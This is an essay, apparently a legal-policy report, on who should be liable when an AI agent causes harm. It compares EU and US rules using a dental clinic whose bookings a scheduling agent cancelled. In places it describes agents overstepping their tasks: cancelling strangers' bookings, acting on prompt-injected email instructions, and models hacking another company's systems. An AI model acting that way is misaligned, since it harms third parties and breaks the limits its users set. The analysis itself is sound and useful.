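The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their national laws into line, and the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

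The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant material, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful for an agent's logs. Unlike the withdrawn directive, Article 9 is not limited to high-risk AI.

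Article 10 then provides several presumptions:

| What the claimant must establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product was defective, and such a defect typically leads to damage like this | Causal link |
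| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. For example, a vendor that has lost its test results might commission new tests to show that its agent was safe, and one facing a presumed causal link might prove that somebody made the harmful change by hand.

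The rule in the final row helps claimants more in some countries than in others. In Ireland, civil claimants need only prove that something is more likely than not, so a claimant who can show a likely defect seems to have proved it already. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so a claimant there gains much more from a rule that requires only likelihood.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes how the EU's Court of Justice had already eased the burden of proof under the old law. In a 2015 case against Boston Scientific, the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case against Sanofi Pasteur, it let national courts rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling may be especially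 useful to people harmed by AI agents, since agents that run on the same model may share its faults.

Manufacturers also have defences that do not depend on rebutting a presumption. For example, they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. AI companies are likely to use it when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They usually cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software or updates under their control.

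The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, including makers of defective components, and to importers if the manufacturer is outside the EU. It seldom applies to a mere account holder. In the dental example, the vendor would count as the manufacturer of the agent, and the laboratory might count as the manufacturer of a component, the model. The dental practice, which only uses the agent, would become a manufacturer if it built its own agent, substantially modified the vendor's and then put it into service, or presented the vendor's agent as its own product. Changing ordinary settings would probably not be enough, but offering patients a chatbot under the practice's name might be.

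The directive also excludes most business losses. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. Financial losses count only if they result from damage that the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's decision to make customers bear losses from its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

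The clinic therefore has no claim under the directive for its $40,000, even if it can prove a defect. But a patient might have a claim against the vendor for injury if the agent cancelled an urgent appointment and an infection spread before the patient could get another.

### Presuming a malfunction

American courts could adopt Hiller and Sewell's proposed presumption of AI malfunction without new legislation. It would apply when an AI system is advanced, opaque and used for consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut it by explaining how the system reached its decisions. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would also make a defect easier to establish by allowing courts to infer one.

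Hiller and Sewell apply their presumption to a pending employment case about disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Ordinarily, the claimant must identify a specific practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, but the claimant can still win by offering a workable alternative that the employer refused. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains these steps using *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over software that screens job applicants.

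A rejected applicant may find even the first step difficult, because they can see their own rejection but not how the software treated other applicants. Hiller and Sewell argue that the presumed malfunction should lead to a further presumption of disparate impact. The company would then have to disclose how its system works or risk losing the case. The presumption would matter more now because an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, so fewer claimants can expect government help.

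The proposal's weakness is that none of its three conditions suggests that anything went wrong. An opaque system may make fair decisions. The derailment in *Turnipseed* was some evidence of carelessness, but opacity mainly shows that outsiders cannot check the system. The proposal would be easier to defend if it also required claimants to show some sign of a bad decision, such as an unexplained rejection of a clearly qualified applicant.

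*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) goes further and argues that even harm caused by AI does not necessarily indicate a malfunction. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of all risk. This is reasonable for the people who buy and use an agent, but neither a job applicant nor the clinic has agreed to the risk.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan judges a malfunction by what the system did. If a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) behaved much as a person committing a serious wrong would, the claimant could take a negligence case to the jury without further evidence of a breach. Such behaviour is a better reason to suspect carelessness than opacity is. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to economic harm from such behaviour, which could help the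 clinic because its loss is purely financial.

### The clinic's claim under each text

Suppose that each of these rules applied to the clinic and that its records had already linked the cancellations to the practice's account.

| Text | Main defendant | What the court could presume | What the clinic would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's Article 8 | Dental practice | Carelessness and its link to the loss | Certainty that the law covers lost bookings |
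| AI Liability Directive | Practice or vendor | The link between proven carelessness and the cancellations | Proof of carelessness |
| Product Liability Directive | Vendor or laboratory | A defect and its link to the damage | A loss that the directive covers |
| Hiller and Sewell | Vendor or laboratory | A malfunction | A consequential decision about an individual |

Article 8 comes closest to solving the clinic's problem because it is the only one of the four that would require the dental practice to justify its conduct when the clinic has little more than the account records. If the practice proved that it had chosen, set up, monitored and updated the agent properly, the clinic would have to claim against the vendor instead.

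None of the four presumes whose agent caused the harm, but the Product Liability Directive gives claimants a useful way to find a manufacturer. A claimant who cannot identify a liable company in the EU can ask a distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable if it does not name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. This resembles Florida's rule that a car's owner must name the driver.

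## Choosing between developer, deployer and account holder

The clinic can identify only the dental practice that holds the account, but the vendor decided what its scheduling agent could change, and the laboratory trained the model. A legislature choosing which of them to presume responsible can consider who controls the agent, who has access to evidence, who can pay, who is easiest to identify, and who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

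### Household users, small businesses and vendors

The grounds do not all point to the same defendant. The table compares a household user, a small business such as the dental practice, and a vendor with thousands of customers.

| Ground | Household user | Small business | Large vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Chooses the task | Chooses the task and what the agent can reach | Sets built-in limits and updates the agent |
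| Evidence | Own messages | Own messages and settings | Logs, test results and other customers' complaints |
| Ability to pay | Usually little | Some, perhaps through insurance | Usually the most |
| Identification | Difficult without the provider's records | Easier, since it trades under its own name | Easy if the victim knows which product was involved |
| Cheap precautions | Giving narrow instructions | Limiting permissions | Fixing faults that many customers share |

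A household user who subscribes to a finished product controls little beyond the choice of task. Andrew, whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, had more control than most users because he ran the agent framework himself. The dental practice decides which calendars and passwords its agent can use. The vendor can change every customer's agent with one update, but it does not know in advance what each customer will ask for.

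The vendor also has evidence that no single customer has. If an agent causes trouble on 30 of 10,000 accounts, a given customer has only a 0.3% chance of having seen the problem on its own account, while the vendor may have received 30 complaints.

Ability to pay is a poor reason on its own for presuming a party liable, since it would justify holding any wealthy bystander liable. It matters more for deterrence. A household user with $5,000 in savings cannot pay much of a $40,000 claim, and so has less reason to be careful than someone who would have to pay all of it. A presumption against such users would ruin some of them and still leave their victims largely uncompensated.

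The best argument for choosing the account holder is that it is easy to identify. The clinic's records lead to an account in the practice's name but may not show which company's product the practice was using.

### Ten thousand account holders

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same scheduling agent, and its model sometimes cancels strangers' bookings to free a slot. The developer can fix the model for $1 million. Equivalent checks, such as having an employee approve every cancellation, would cost each account holder $400, or $4 million in all. The developer should act because it can prevent the same harm at a quarter of the cost.

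Account holders should set the agent's permissions, because they can do so at lower cost than the developer. Each of the 10,000 account holders can restrict the agent to the holder's own calendar for $50, or $500,000 in all. The developer does not know which calendars each customer is entitled to change, and at $200 a customer, finding out would cost it $2 million.

Whether the parties take precautions depends partly on who pays for the harm. Suppose a fault in the model would cause 30 losses of $40,000 each, or $1.2 million in total, and excessive permissions would cause another 20, or $800,000. One precaution would prevent all the losses from the model's fault, and another would prevent all those from excessive permissions.

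An account holder that had to pay for the model's fault would face an average cost of $120, so it would not spend $400 on checks. It would spend $50 on limiting permissions, because losses from excessive permissions would cost it $80 on average. A developer that had to pay for everything would fix the model, but it would not spend $2 million to prevent $800,000 of those losses.

| Who pays for the losses | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
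|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all | Model fix | $1 million | $800,000 | $1.8 million |
| Account holders pay for all | Limited permissions | $500,000 | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Each pays for the losses it can prevent more cheaply | Both | $1.5 million | None | $1.5 million |

Contracts could in theory correct a law that made one side pay for everything. If account holders were liable, each would gain by paying up to $120 more for a safer model, and the developer could cover the cost of the fix by charging an extra $100. If the developer were liable, it could give a discount to customers that restricted their agents. But a dental practice is unlikely to know about the fault or be able to judge whether the developer has fixed it. This is a good reason to make developers pay for faults in their models.

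The clinic, however, does not know whether its loss is one of the 30 or one of the 20. If the law divides responsibility by cause, someone has to answer the claim before anyone knows the cause. That could be the account holder, because the clinic can find it, even if the developer should ultimately bear the cost. Which party the law should presume liable therefore depends heavily on whether the first payer can recover its money from the party responsible.

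### The AI LEAD Act

The debate in Washington has focused on developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reported. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, would rely on existing liability laws instead of new rules. But Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is legally unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

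The U.S. *AI LEAD Act* would settle much of that in users' favour. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The claimant would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the developer was careless in its design, was careless in its instructions or warnings, broke an express warranty, or was responsible for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The claimant would also have to prove that this failure caused the harm. For a defective design, the claimant would generally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

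The bill allows a court to infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The court does not have to draw this inference, so the rule helps the clinic less than a presumption would.

The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which includes the dental practice. The vendor would count as a developer because it designed the scheduling agent. A deployer is liable as if it were a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A deployer is not liable merely for owning or using a system under licence.

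A deployer can also ask to be dismissed from the case. The court must agree if the developer is already a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment, provided that the deployer did not modify or misuse the system. The practice would therefore want the clinic to sue the vendor too. Unlike Florida's camera law, which requires car owners to name drivers, the bill does not require the practice to name the vendor.

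If the developer cannot be made to pay for the harm, for example because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be held liable in its place and to the same extent. The deployer may then claim the money back from the developer, including its own legal fees, but this right is of little use if the developer cannot pay.

The clinic also might not be able to sue under the bill if it is a company. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which is a major advantage over the EU's product liability rules, but its list of who can sue covers attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A dentist who owned the clinic personally might qualify. Leaving out businesses seems to be a drafting mistake, because the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

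### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers users as well as developers. He and Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced it on October 1, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill and that it would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

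A US Senate bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose intent requirement is poorly suited to agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill sets different tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

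The test for developers looks easier for a claimant to meet, because the claimant would not have to prove what the developer actually knew. Hawley had earlier promised to treat developers and users more alike. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

The clinic probably could not use the bill against the practice, which did not know its agent would touch anyone else's bookings. The clinic might have a claim against the vendor or the laboratory, but only if the cancellations amounted to hacking, which they probably did not if its system let anybody cancel an appointment. The bill fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better, because OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

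Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, has proposed a broader rule. On October 7 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to another release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

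That would help the clinic more than a presumption of carelessness would. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a hearing on September 30 to adopt strict liability for developers. He also thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's rules against unfair practices could already provide some accountability, Roll Call reported.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

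The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. It argues that frontier developers, the companies behind the most powerful models, control the design, data and testing that determine whether a model is safe, while customers can seldom test or fix the model themselves. It adds that victims "can't prove what they can't see" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Institute is an advocate, but its point about evidence is hard to dispute.

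The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products under state law and their developers as the manufacturers. A developer could avoid this if it proved by a preponderance of the evidence that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. If the evidence on either point was evenly balanced, the developer would lose that point, as under Morgan's rule on presumptions.

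The exception for substantial alterations is narrow. It does not cover routine fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) or changes to a model's instructions. It also does not cover modifications that the developer knew, or should have known, would become possible once the model was released. A developer that published a model with easily removed safeguards might therefore remain responsible after somebody removed them.

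The developer's burden applies only to this exception. The clinic would still have to prove that the model was defective under the state's existing product liability law, which often excludes purely financial losses. Developers must preserve logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the developer cannot produce relevant records, the court may draw an adverse inference against it, which could help the clinic prove its case.

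Users can also be liable under the bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), although the paper's summary says that liability falls only on frontier developers. The bill makes distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable if their acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. "Deployer" includes anyone who uses the model, so the dental practice could be liable if it had configured the agent badly.

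The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* makes frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It exempts independent deployers and end users from this liability, although other laws would still apply to them. The clinic's $40,000 is far below the $1 billion threshold.

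| Proposal | Main target | What the claimant must prove | How a defendant can avoid liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect, and causation | A deployer can leave if a solvent developer is in the case | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | An operator's knowledge, or a developer's lack of reasonable precautions | A developer can show reasonable precautions | Announced in October 2026 |
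| CLAIM Act | Developers | That the developer's agent caused harm | Reasonable care is no defence | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers | A defect and causation | A developer can prove substantial alteration | Model bill for the states |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model | Reasonable care is no defence | Model bill for the states |

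None of the five appears to presume that an account holder was careless or had directed its agent. The stand-in rule in the AI LEAD Act comes closest, but it still requires the claimant to prove a case against the absent developer.

### Drivers and bank customers

Legislators have protected users of other automated systems. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an approved self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, which answers to regulators for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The user must still respond to a valid takeover request and keeps other duties, such as insuring the car.

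This would be a good model for a household user who has bought a finished agent. The user cannot correct the software's driving, and prosecuting them would do little to improve it. However, the Act protects users only in vehicles that have been officially approved against the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. No regulator has approved the dental practice's scheduling agent.

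The immunity in the 2024 Act covers prosecution. For damages, Britain relies on the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether the software or the sensors failed. The user's side pays first, but it has compulsory insurance and a right to recover the money, neither of which a bare presumption against account holders would provide.

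Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a bank that tries to hold a consumer liable for a disputed electronic transfer must prove either that the consumer authorised it or that the conditions for making the consumer pay for an unauthorised transfer were met. A consumer who promptly reports a stolen card usually loses no more than $50. The bank designed the security system and keeps its records, so it makes sense to require the bank to explain what happened.

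By the same reasoning, a vendor should have to explain its agent's actions. But two features of the banking rule favour a stricter approach to businesses. First, the rule covers only accounts for personal, family or household purposes, and a business whose bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure may have to bear the loss from a transfer it never authorised. Second, a consumer who voluntarily gives someone a card or password is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

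The dental practice gave its agent access on purpose, so it is more like a customer who lends out a card than one whose card is stolen, although lending a card to a person differs from buying software with a hidden fault. The banking rule also divides a loss between two parties to a contract, whereas the clinic is a stranger. If a rule excused the practice, the clinic would bear the loss unless it could recover from someone else.

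These examples make a fairly strong case for exempting household users of finished products. They give less support to exempting businesses, which can choose their suppliers and control what an agent may change.

### Open-weight models and absent developers

Making developers pay works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The developer may not know who has a copy, and cannot monitor copies or force anyone to update them. In the example with 10,000 account holders, the developer could still spend $1 million on a fix, but it would not prevent harm from copies that nobody updated. The person running the model may then be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

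Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the person who removed the safeguards also runs the agent, there seems to be little reason to exempt them.

The Future of Life Institute would make the original frontier developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. This gives developers a reason to think carefully before they publish a model, since they cannot recall it later, but it may also discourage some useful releases. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

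Developers may also be abroad, bankrupt or anonymous. The U.S. Senate bill would bar foreign developers from deploying their systems in the United States unless they appointed a representative there to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would publish a register of these representatives. These rules would help a claimant start a case, but would not ensure that the developer had money in the United States to pay a judgment.

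A stand-in rule would make the deployer liable for an absent developer's mistakes. The deployer at least chose the developer, and the rule would give it a reason to check whether the developer is solvent and insured. However, the deployer would have to defend a design it had never seen, without the relevant records. A legislature could limit this problem by applying the rule only to business users and capping their liability.

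### Careless settings

Sometimes the user is at fault. The practice might give its agent an administrator's password to a booking system that several clinics share, because that is quicker than setting up a restricted account. No developer can cheaply prevent this for every customer.

The AI LEAD Act would not cover such a mistake. It holds a deployer liable only if the deployer intentionally misused the product or deliberately changed it in a way the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Handing over the wrong password is careless, but it is probably neither of these. The bill allows stronger state laws, so the clinic might still sue the practice for ordinary negligence, but it would have to prove what settings the practice had chosen.

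A narrower presumption could fill this gap. Once the clinic had traced the agent to the practice's account, the court could presume that the practice had given the agent more access than it needed. The practice knows its settings and can change them for $50. The vendor would be responsible for the agent's design. This divides responsibility according to the costs in the example, and the practice would not have to explain how someone else trained the model.

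### Recourse and indemnity clauses

Recourse is a claim that someone who has paid the victim brings against another person who should share the cost. If several parties are liable for the same harm, one that has paid more than its share can seek contribution from the others. An indemnity can require one party to repay everything another has paid, often including legal fees.

Suppose the practice pays the clinic $40,000 and a court later finds the vendor 75% responsible. The practice should recover $30,000 and bear $10,000. But software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the practice pays $200 a month and the cap applies to this claim, the practice can recover only $2,400 and would bear the remaining $37,600, nearly four times its share.

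Contracts can also shift the loss to the practice when the law makes the vendor pay first. If the practice has agreed to indemnify the vendor for any claim arising from its use of the agent, the vendor can pay the clinic $40,000 and then recover that amount from the practice. The clinic still gets its money, but the vendor has less reason to fix the agent.

According to the Future of Life Institute, AI developers routinely use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies. It gives no figures, but a dental practice that accepts standard terms online, for example, has little chance to negotiate them. Both of the Institute's model bills would void any clause requiring another party in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer. Under the product liability bill, defendants could still seek contribution from one another in proportion to each one's role in causing the harm.

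The U.S. Senate bill would stop developers from using contracts to waive customers' rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. That might defeat the $2,400 cap, since the vendor counts as a developer. It is less clear whether the bill would defeat an indemnity clause, because the vendor would still be liable to the clinic and the practice would have to repay the vendor.

The model bills leave a different gap. They void indemnities in favour of frontier developers, so the laboratory could not make the clinic pay the laboratory's share. The vendor only built an agent on the laboratory's model, so it is probably not a frontier developer and could still make the clinic pay the vendor's share.

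A complete ban on indemnity clauses would be too broad. A vendor may reasonably promise to cover claims caused by its own software if the customer promises to cover claims caused by excessive permissions. Such a contract gives each side a reason to take the precautions it can take most cheaply. A better rule would void a clause only to the extent that it makes the customer pay for the vendor's share of the fault.

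## Evidence that rebuts the presumption

The dental practice can contest a presumption of liability by denying that the agent or the instruction was its own, or by accepting that the agent was working for it and showing that it took reasonable care. With the first defence, there is usually someone else the harmed clinic could sue, at least in theory. The second may leave the clinic with nobody to sue, because an agent can do harm even when everyone has been careful.

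The evidence needed to rebut the presumption depends on what the statute presumes. If the statute presumes only that the agent was working for the practice, the practice can rebut this by showing that a stranger controlled the agent. If it presumes carelessness, the practice must also show that its own carelessness did not give the stranger access.

| Defence | Best evidence | Who usually holds it | Should it succeed? |
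|---|---|---|---|
| Someone took over the account | Logins from an unknown device, a changed password | Vendor | Yes, if the practice protected its account |
| An outsider planted instructions | The planted text and what the agent did next | Vendor, sometimes the practice | Only on who gave the instruction |
| The model was defective | Test results, other customers' complaints | Vendor and laboratory | Seldom by itself |
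| The practice took reasonable care | Permission settings, approvals, activity reports | Practice and vendor | Yes |
| The agent acted on its own | Logs with no matching instruction | Vendor | No |

### A stolen password

A login record might show that somebody signed in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar device, changed the password and told the agent to cancel the clinic's bookings. The vendor holds that record, although the clinic may have received an automatic email about the new login. Evidence like this should defeat a presumption that the clinic directed the agent. A statement that the account "may have been hacked" should not be enough, since any account holder could make it.

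Some thefts leave no such trace. A correct password proves only that somebody knew it, and an intruder who used the practice's own computer would look like a receptionist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

If the statute presumes carelessness, the practice should also have to show how it protected the account, for example with a second login step. The European Parliament's 2020 draft set a similar condition for its defence of unauthorised activation.

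Sometimes a thief gets in through a weakness in the vendor's security. In its 2019 report for the European Commission, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives the example of a hacker who gets into a home's Wi-Fi through an insecure household device. If the victim shows that an internet-connected kettle broke a cybersecurity rule, the kettle's producer must prove that a different device caused the damage. A vendor that broke a rule on login security could likewise have to prove that the thief got in some other way.

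### Instructions planted by an outsider

A stranger can also give an agent instructions without entering the account, by putting them in material the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because language models receive both their user's instructions and the material they read as text, and do not reliably tell the two apart. For example, somebody might email the practice a booking request with a hidden line telling the agent to clear the clinic's diary. If the agent does so, the practice may still have the email, but it would also need the vendor's record showing that the agent read it just before the cancellations.

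The practice can fairly argue that it is also a victim. It didn't write the instruction or want the result, and its staff cannot check everything the agent reads without losing most of the benefit of using it. The agent obeyed because of a weakness in the model or the vendor's design, which the practice cannot fix. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's lenient view of misuse by bad actors supports this argument.

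The clinic can reply that the outsider used access the practice had granted. The practice chose to run an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also cancel strangers' bookings. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, and a third party's wrongdoing usually does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it created the risk of that wrongdoing. If the sender cannot be traced, a complete defence would leave the clinic with the loss. A dishonest practice could also easily abuse the defence by emailing the instruction to itself.

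The clinic has the better argument against a business. A planted instruction should rebut a presumption that the practice ordered the cancellations, but not a presumption that the practice was careless. Limiting the agent to the practice's own calendar, which cost $50 in the earlier example, would have made the instruction harmless. A household user whose product has no such setting has a stronger case for being excused, and the vendor should then have to answer the claim.

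### A defective model

The practice is unlikely to prove a defect by itself, because the laboratory holds the test results and the vendor receives the complaints. It could give the agent the same task again, but agents may behave differently each time, and the vendor may have changed the model since. If the fault appears once in every 1,000 runs, a practice that repeated the task 100 times would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

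Even if the model is shown to be defective, the practice may also have been careless. The model may tend to take other people's slots, and the practice may have given it a password that let it do so. The defect should therefore rebut a presumption of carelessness only if it would have caused the loss even with sensible settings, for example because the agent got around a limit that the practice had set. Otherwise, the defect is a reason for the vendor or the laboratory to share the cost.

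The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would give users of autonomous technology even less protection where the technology does work that an employee might have done. In its example, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. The group would hold the hospital liable even though it met every duty of care, because replacing a human helper with a machine should not let it avoid liability. Since this reasoning does not show that the hospital was careless, it supports a separate rule of vicarious liability rather than a harsher presumption.

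### Reasonable permissions, approvals and monitoring

A presumption of carelessness is rebuttable only if proof of care is a defence. The Expert Group's report would place much the same duties on operators as Article 8 of the Parliament's 2020 draft, but it would also require producers to design and describe their products so that operators can comply. A vendor that never mentioned its agent's access to shared booking systems could hardly blame the practice using it for leaving that access open.

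The precautions must be relevant to the harm. Prompt software updates would not help the practice rebut the presumption if the problem was an administrator's password. Monitoring matters here because the agent cancelled bookings for a week. Suppose the clinic lost $8,000 on each of five working days. A practice that read the agent's activity report every evening would have stopped the agent after the first day, so poor monitoring would account for $32,000 of the $40,000, even if the practice had chosen the agent's settings well.

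Evidence that staff approved the agent's actions can help or hurt the practice. If a receptionist saw a request to cancel twelve appointments at another clinic and approved it, the practice's position is much worse. But approvals prove very little if the same receptionist approves 200 vaguely worded requests a day. *Acting with AI* concedes that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they stop paying attention.

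The paper also considers users who switch on an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without asking. An informed and specific choice to do this may increase the user's share of the blame, but it does not cover everything the agent might do. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies has not agreed to let it invent defamatory claims about a stranger. A practice that lets its agent manage its own bookings unsupervised has not obviously agreed to let it manage a separate clinic's bookings.

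Courts have not settled how much care is enough. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may give developers some guidance. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling on that allegation would offer little guidance on how much care a dental practice should take.

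### AB 316 and the agent that acted on its own

The practice's last defence is that it gave a sensible instruction and the agent decided by itself to cancel the bookings. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars this defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would apply to the practice, the vendor and the laboratory.

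The ban exists because agents are supposed to act autonomously, so an autonomy defence would be available in nearly every case. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), the bill's author wanted companies that benefit from AI to answer for its harms, and to vet AI products before using them. The analysis found no defendant that had used the defence successfully, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot, so the law is mainly a precaution.

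Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The practice could therefore argue that a clinic employee had cancelled the bookings, that nobody could have foreseen the cancellations, or that the vendor was mostly to blame. Blaming the vendor might not reduce what the clinic can collect from the practice, because California generally makes each defendant who shares the blame liable for the full economic loss.

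The argument about foreseeability could bring back much of what AB 316 bars. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observes that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers cannot foresee. If a practice argues that the cancellations were unforeseeable because its agent is unpredictable, it is making nearly the same defense that AB 316 bars.

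Blycha and colleagues answer this much as Lior does, by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. They add that agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a deployer ought to know of the risk. This argument is convincing for an agent with the power to cancel bookings, but less so for a scheduling agent that got into the clinic's system through a software flaw nobody knew about.

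AB 316 removes an excuse but does not shift the burden of proof. The practice could still win without saying anything if the clinic had no evidence of carelessness. Adding a presumption that account holders direct their agents might conflict with AB 316, because evidence that the agent acted on its own is evidence that the practice did not direct it. Legislators could avoid this by presuming that the agent was working for the practice, which can be true even if the agent chose its own methods.

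### The records that matter

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Prompts | What the practice asked the agent to do |
| Tool calls, the agent's commands to other software | What the agent read and changed, and in what order |
| Approvals | Who agreed to an action, and what they saw when they did |
| Permission settings | What the agent could reach at the time |

The log may also contain the model's written reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because it does not always reflect what produced the action.

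*Acting with AI* would have courts use the log to determine four things about the step that caused the harm: whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party. Suppose the practice asked its agent to fill gaps in the diary, and the agent cancelled the clinic's bookings to free up patients. The first two answers are yes, and the third depends on the permission settings. The agent affected a third party, so if nobody confirmed the cancellations, the vendor would have to explain why its product did not request confirmation, unless the practice had turned those requests off.

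The practice may hold few of these records. The vendor typically stores them, decides how long to keep them and may be liable if they reveal a design fault. The paper acknowledges this conflict of interest. In an American lawsuit, the practice could subpoena the records. But if the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days and the clinic's lawyer first writes after 60, they will be gone. The practice then has to prove it took care without them, although its only mistake may have been its choice of vendor.

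### Who should pay for missing logs

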